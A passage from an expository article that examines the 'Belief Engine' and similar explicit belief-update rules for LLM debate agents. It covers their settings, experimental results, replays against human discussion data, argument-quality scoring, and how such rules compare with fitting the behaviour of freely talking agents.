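The factor 1 + sγ takes the place of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, but it is calculated from a quality score and a setting rather than an estimate of how probable the evidence is. With uptake at or below 1, no single argument can more than double the odds, so even a proof can't settle a question. Many weak arguments can also outweigh a few strong ones. At full uptake, ten different arguments with a strength of 0.2 multiply the odds by 6.2, while two with a strength of 0.9 multiply them by only 3.6. But in a controlled test, repeating equivalent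 evidence three or five times left the stance unchanged, as Bayes' rule requires.

### What the settings change

Yang and colleagues tested the settings in 15-round debates on compulsory voting against a scripted opponent. The agent's stance started at about 0.93. With GPT-4o mini, it ended at 0.81 when uptake was 0.2 and at −0.49 when uptake was 1.0. Higher anchoring kept the final stance closer to the starting one. With uptake fixed at 0.4, the final stance was −0.37 when anchoring was 0.2 and 0.80 when it was 1.0.

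The formula makes results like these close to inevitable. The differences between agents with the same settings but different language models are more informative. At full uptake, the final stance was −0.96 with Qwen 3.5 9B and −0.99 with Gemma 4 E4B. The language model still affects the stance through the arguments that enter the log. Under the formula, these include the agent's own later arguments, which carry the same weight as its opponent's, so an agent can partly persuade itself.

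These tests also used an early version of the program that had a bookkeeping flaw. When a stronger paraphrase replaced a weaker argument in memory, the stance kept the weaker argument's contribution. The arguments marked as counting therefore might not add up to the stance, even though the system was meant to account for each change. The newer version recalculates the stance from the current list of arguments.

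Yang and colleagues then compared the Belief Engine with agents that reconsidered their stance after each message. Pairs of agents started at 0.75 and −0.75 and debated one of five topics for 15 rounds. A model scored the final positions without knowing which method had produced each text. The average gap between the two agents was 0.53 with the Belief Engine, 1.12 with plain reconsideration and 1.02 when the reconsidering agents also retrieved stored arguments. The Belief Engine's gap was the smallest on all five topics. With only five topics, even a result this consistent gives a p-value of 0.0625 in a test that treats each topic as one observation.

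A smaller gap between the agents' stances doesn't make a simulation better. The Belief Engine's uptake was 0.2 in these debates, and a lower setting would presumably have kept the agents further apart. Ordinary agents in the DEBATE study converged more than people did. In three earlier debates on compulsory voting, Belief Engine agents running on GPT-5.4 mini passed each other. On average, the supporter went from 0.75 to −0.37 and the opponent from −0.75 to −0.08, so the former supporter ended up more opposed than the original opponent. A log can list the arguments behind these changes, but few pairs of people would change their stances this way.

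### Replaying human discussions

To compare the rule with people, Yang and colleagues replayed the discussions of 2,495 DEBATE participants. They started from each person's first private rating, added the arguments extracted from the messages that person received, and compared the resulting stance with the person's final private rating. They chose the settings using some discussion groups and tested them on others. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) on the scale from −1 to 1. Each of the three subgroups has its own settings.

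| Participants | Number | Error if we assume no change | Error with the Belief Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,495 | 0.489 | 0.466 |
| Moved in the direction of the arguments | 542 | 0.718 | 0.395 |
| Moved against the arguments | 400 | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| Did not move | 1,379 | 0.000 | 0.006 |

Across all participants, the error is about 5 percent lower than if we assume nobody changed. Even this small gain may not come from the arguments. A simpler method, which added the net weight of the arguments to the unchanged first rating, only reduced the error to 0.488. The Belief Engine can also shrink the first rating. For example, with anchoring at 0.5, a person who starts at 0.91 drops to 0.64 before hearing any arguments. People with extreme first ratings have more room to move toward the middle than away from it, so shrinking their ratings improves the forecast regardless of what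 they heard. Repeating the replay with the same anchoring but no arguments would show how much of the gain comes from shrinking.

The gain is much larger for people who moved in the direction of the arguments, but researchers can't use it to forecast. Yang and colleagues sorted people into groups by comparing their first and final ratings. A new participant's final rating is what researchers are trying to predict, so they can't know which group's settings to use.

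The low error in that group also doesn't show that the arguments persuaded its members. If everyone who changed had done so for unrelated reasons, about half would still have moved in the direction of the arguments, and a high uptake would have fitted that half well. Of the 942 people who changed, 542 (58 percent) moved in that direction. The arguments probably persuaded some of them, but the replay doesn't show which ones.

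Even a person's first and final ratings together may not determine the settings. For 958 of 2,441 participants, Yang and colleagues found two different pairs of settings that led from the same first rating and arguments to the same final stance. In 869 of these cases, the two paths were at least 0.20 apart at some point.

### Who decides what counts as a strong argument

The classifier that scores arguments was trained on about 30,000 short arguments collected for *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019). Ten crowd workers judged each argument by saying whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech, regardless of their own opinion. They agreed well on which side an argument supported (0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but barely on its quality (0.12). Gretz and colleagues consider the low agreement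 on quality acceptable for a subjective question. When they split the ten judgments of each argument into two sets of five, the scores from the two sets correlated at 0.42.

The question also measures more than merit. "We should subsidize student loans for reach excelent education" scored 0.05, and its spelling and grammar probably lowered its score as much as its lack of a reason did.

On 100 arguments from the same collection, the classifier's scores correlated with the crowd's at 0.72, while a language model's scores correlated at only 0.09. But the classifier's only input is the text of the claim. It would give the point about blank ballots the same score whether the listener objected to compulsion or to the cost of elections, although the point addresses only the first objection. It also doesn't check whether a claim is true.

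The scores may matter less than how the program divides a message. When Yang and colleagues gave every new argument the same score, the final gap between agents didn't clearly change. When they stored each message as one claim instead of splitting it into an average of 6.3, the gap grew by 1.09, more than half the distance between the two ends of the scale. The formula helps explain this, because with a strength of 0.8 and an uptake of 0.2, one claim multiplies the odds by 1.16 and six multiply them by 2.44. An agent that mentions six points in passing will therefore be more persuasive than one that develops a single point carefully.

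Yang and colleagues recommend checking the scoring against data from the topic under discussion and, where appropriate, involving the public. That would make the standard easier to defend. But on moral and political questions, people disagree about which arguments are good as well as about the conclusion, so someone still has to choose whose ratings to use.

### Other systems with an explicit stance

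In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) represent a belief as a probability calculated from two running counts, one for each side. Their initial total, κ, sets how stubborn the agent is. A language model reads each message and gives it a score e, from 0 to 1, for how strongly it supports the first side. The program adds e to the first count and 1 − e to the second, while the effect of older messages fades. If the electrician agent starts at 0.2 and hears a message scored 0.8, it moves to 0.32 when κ is 4 and to about 0.24 when κ is 16.

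The score e measures which side a message takes and how firmly, but not how good its argument is. The agent moves toward whatever position a message takes, so this design builds in conformity. The Belief Engine, by contrast, is meant to score an argument's merit.

The log still helped Akbar and colleagues find a cause that nobody had designed. They had 20 very pliable agents discuss whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads. The group should have settled near its initial average of 0.50. It did with GPT-5.4, but it ended at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout, close to unanimous support for roads. The log showed that the scores listeners received differed from the beliefs speakers held. With Claude, for example, a belief of 0.35 reached listeners as about 0.24. Small errors in the same direction accumulated over the rounds. Akbar and colleagues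 couldn't tell whether the model had overstated the belief in writing or misread it afterwards, but without the log they might have reported the result as a real consensus.

*ScioMind* updates an agent's belief with a formula that combines its old belief, its neighbours' beliefs and an anchor from memory, whose strength depends on the agent's personality. The formula should give little influence to neighbours with very different beliefs, but as written it multiplies such a neighbour's belief by zero without removing that neighbour from the average. An agent at −0.8 whose only neighbour is at 0.8 therefore moves toward 0, the neutral point. In a log, this change would appear as social influence from a neighbour that the agent is supposed to ignore. Readers can find this flaw by working through the formula, which they couldn't do with a rule hidden in a model's weights.

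*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated person a network of related beliefs instead of a single stance. An argument that short videos reduce attention spans can raise the person's belief in that claim, and through it the belief that social media make people stupid. The network can therefore represent a change that carries over to related questions, which a single number can't. Some simulated people are also more susceptible to logic and others to emotion or authority, so the log can record a cause other than a good reason.

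They also asked real people for their belief after every message, which gives more points of comparison than a first and a final rating. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest shifted early and then moved partly back. GPT-5.4 rated the network's conversations 81 out of 100 for resemblance to human ones, against 80 for real people and about 65 for ordinary language-model agents. However, it based these ratings only on the conversations and the reported beliefs, not on what caused them.

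### Explanation by design and explanation by discovery

The main objection to the Belief Engine is that we can read the cause of a change from its log only because the program allows no other cause. Yang and colleagues accept this, writing that the changes "largely reflect that rule by design", and they treat how language models update on their own as a separate question. If a Belief Engine version of the electrician changes its stance after hearing about blank ballots, we still don't know why the ordinary electrician agent changed its stance.

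*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model finds and scores arguments for and against a decision, and a fixed rule combines them into a recommendation. Someone who disagrees can challenge an argument or its score. Because the rule produces the recommendation, a record of the rule's steps is enough to explain the recommendation to the user.

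If a Belief Engine simulation predicts that rebates would make rural residents less opposed to a fuel tax, the size of the effect depends on the uptake setting the researcher chose, so a policymaker needs more than the simulation's result. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) argues that exploring unknown scenarios requires a plausible mechanism. It cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers on language-model simulations relied mainly on whether the behaviour was believable.

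The alternative is to let agents talk freely and look for the rule they follow. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* did this for pairs of agents running on six models. It explained each change of opinion by the partner's opinion, the model's default view of the topic, a tendency to agree with the statement under discussion, and the first speaker's opening stance. The default view explained the most on its own in every model. The partner's opinion mattered relatively more in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, but these models changed their opinions least.

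Explanations of this kind are about what the models do by themselves, but are less certain. Different mechanisms can produce similar patterns, as *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out for agent-based simulations in general. The estimates can also be weak. Pokharel and Dantu got their best predictions for Llama 3.1 70B, yet in 46 percent of cases they couldn't rule out that an individual agent had no pull toward a hidden anchor.

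A rule found in this way can still show where a designed one is unrealistic. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) tested models with evidence about quantities that changed over time, such as the odds of a die. The models updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires but gave older evidence less weight. The Belief Engine doesn't discount older arguments, so a set of distinct arguments leads to the same final stance in any order. If models also give older arguments less weight, an ordinary agent should end up closer to whichever side it heard last. Researchers could test this by giving the agent the same arguments in reverse order.
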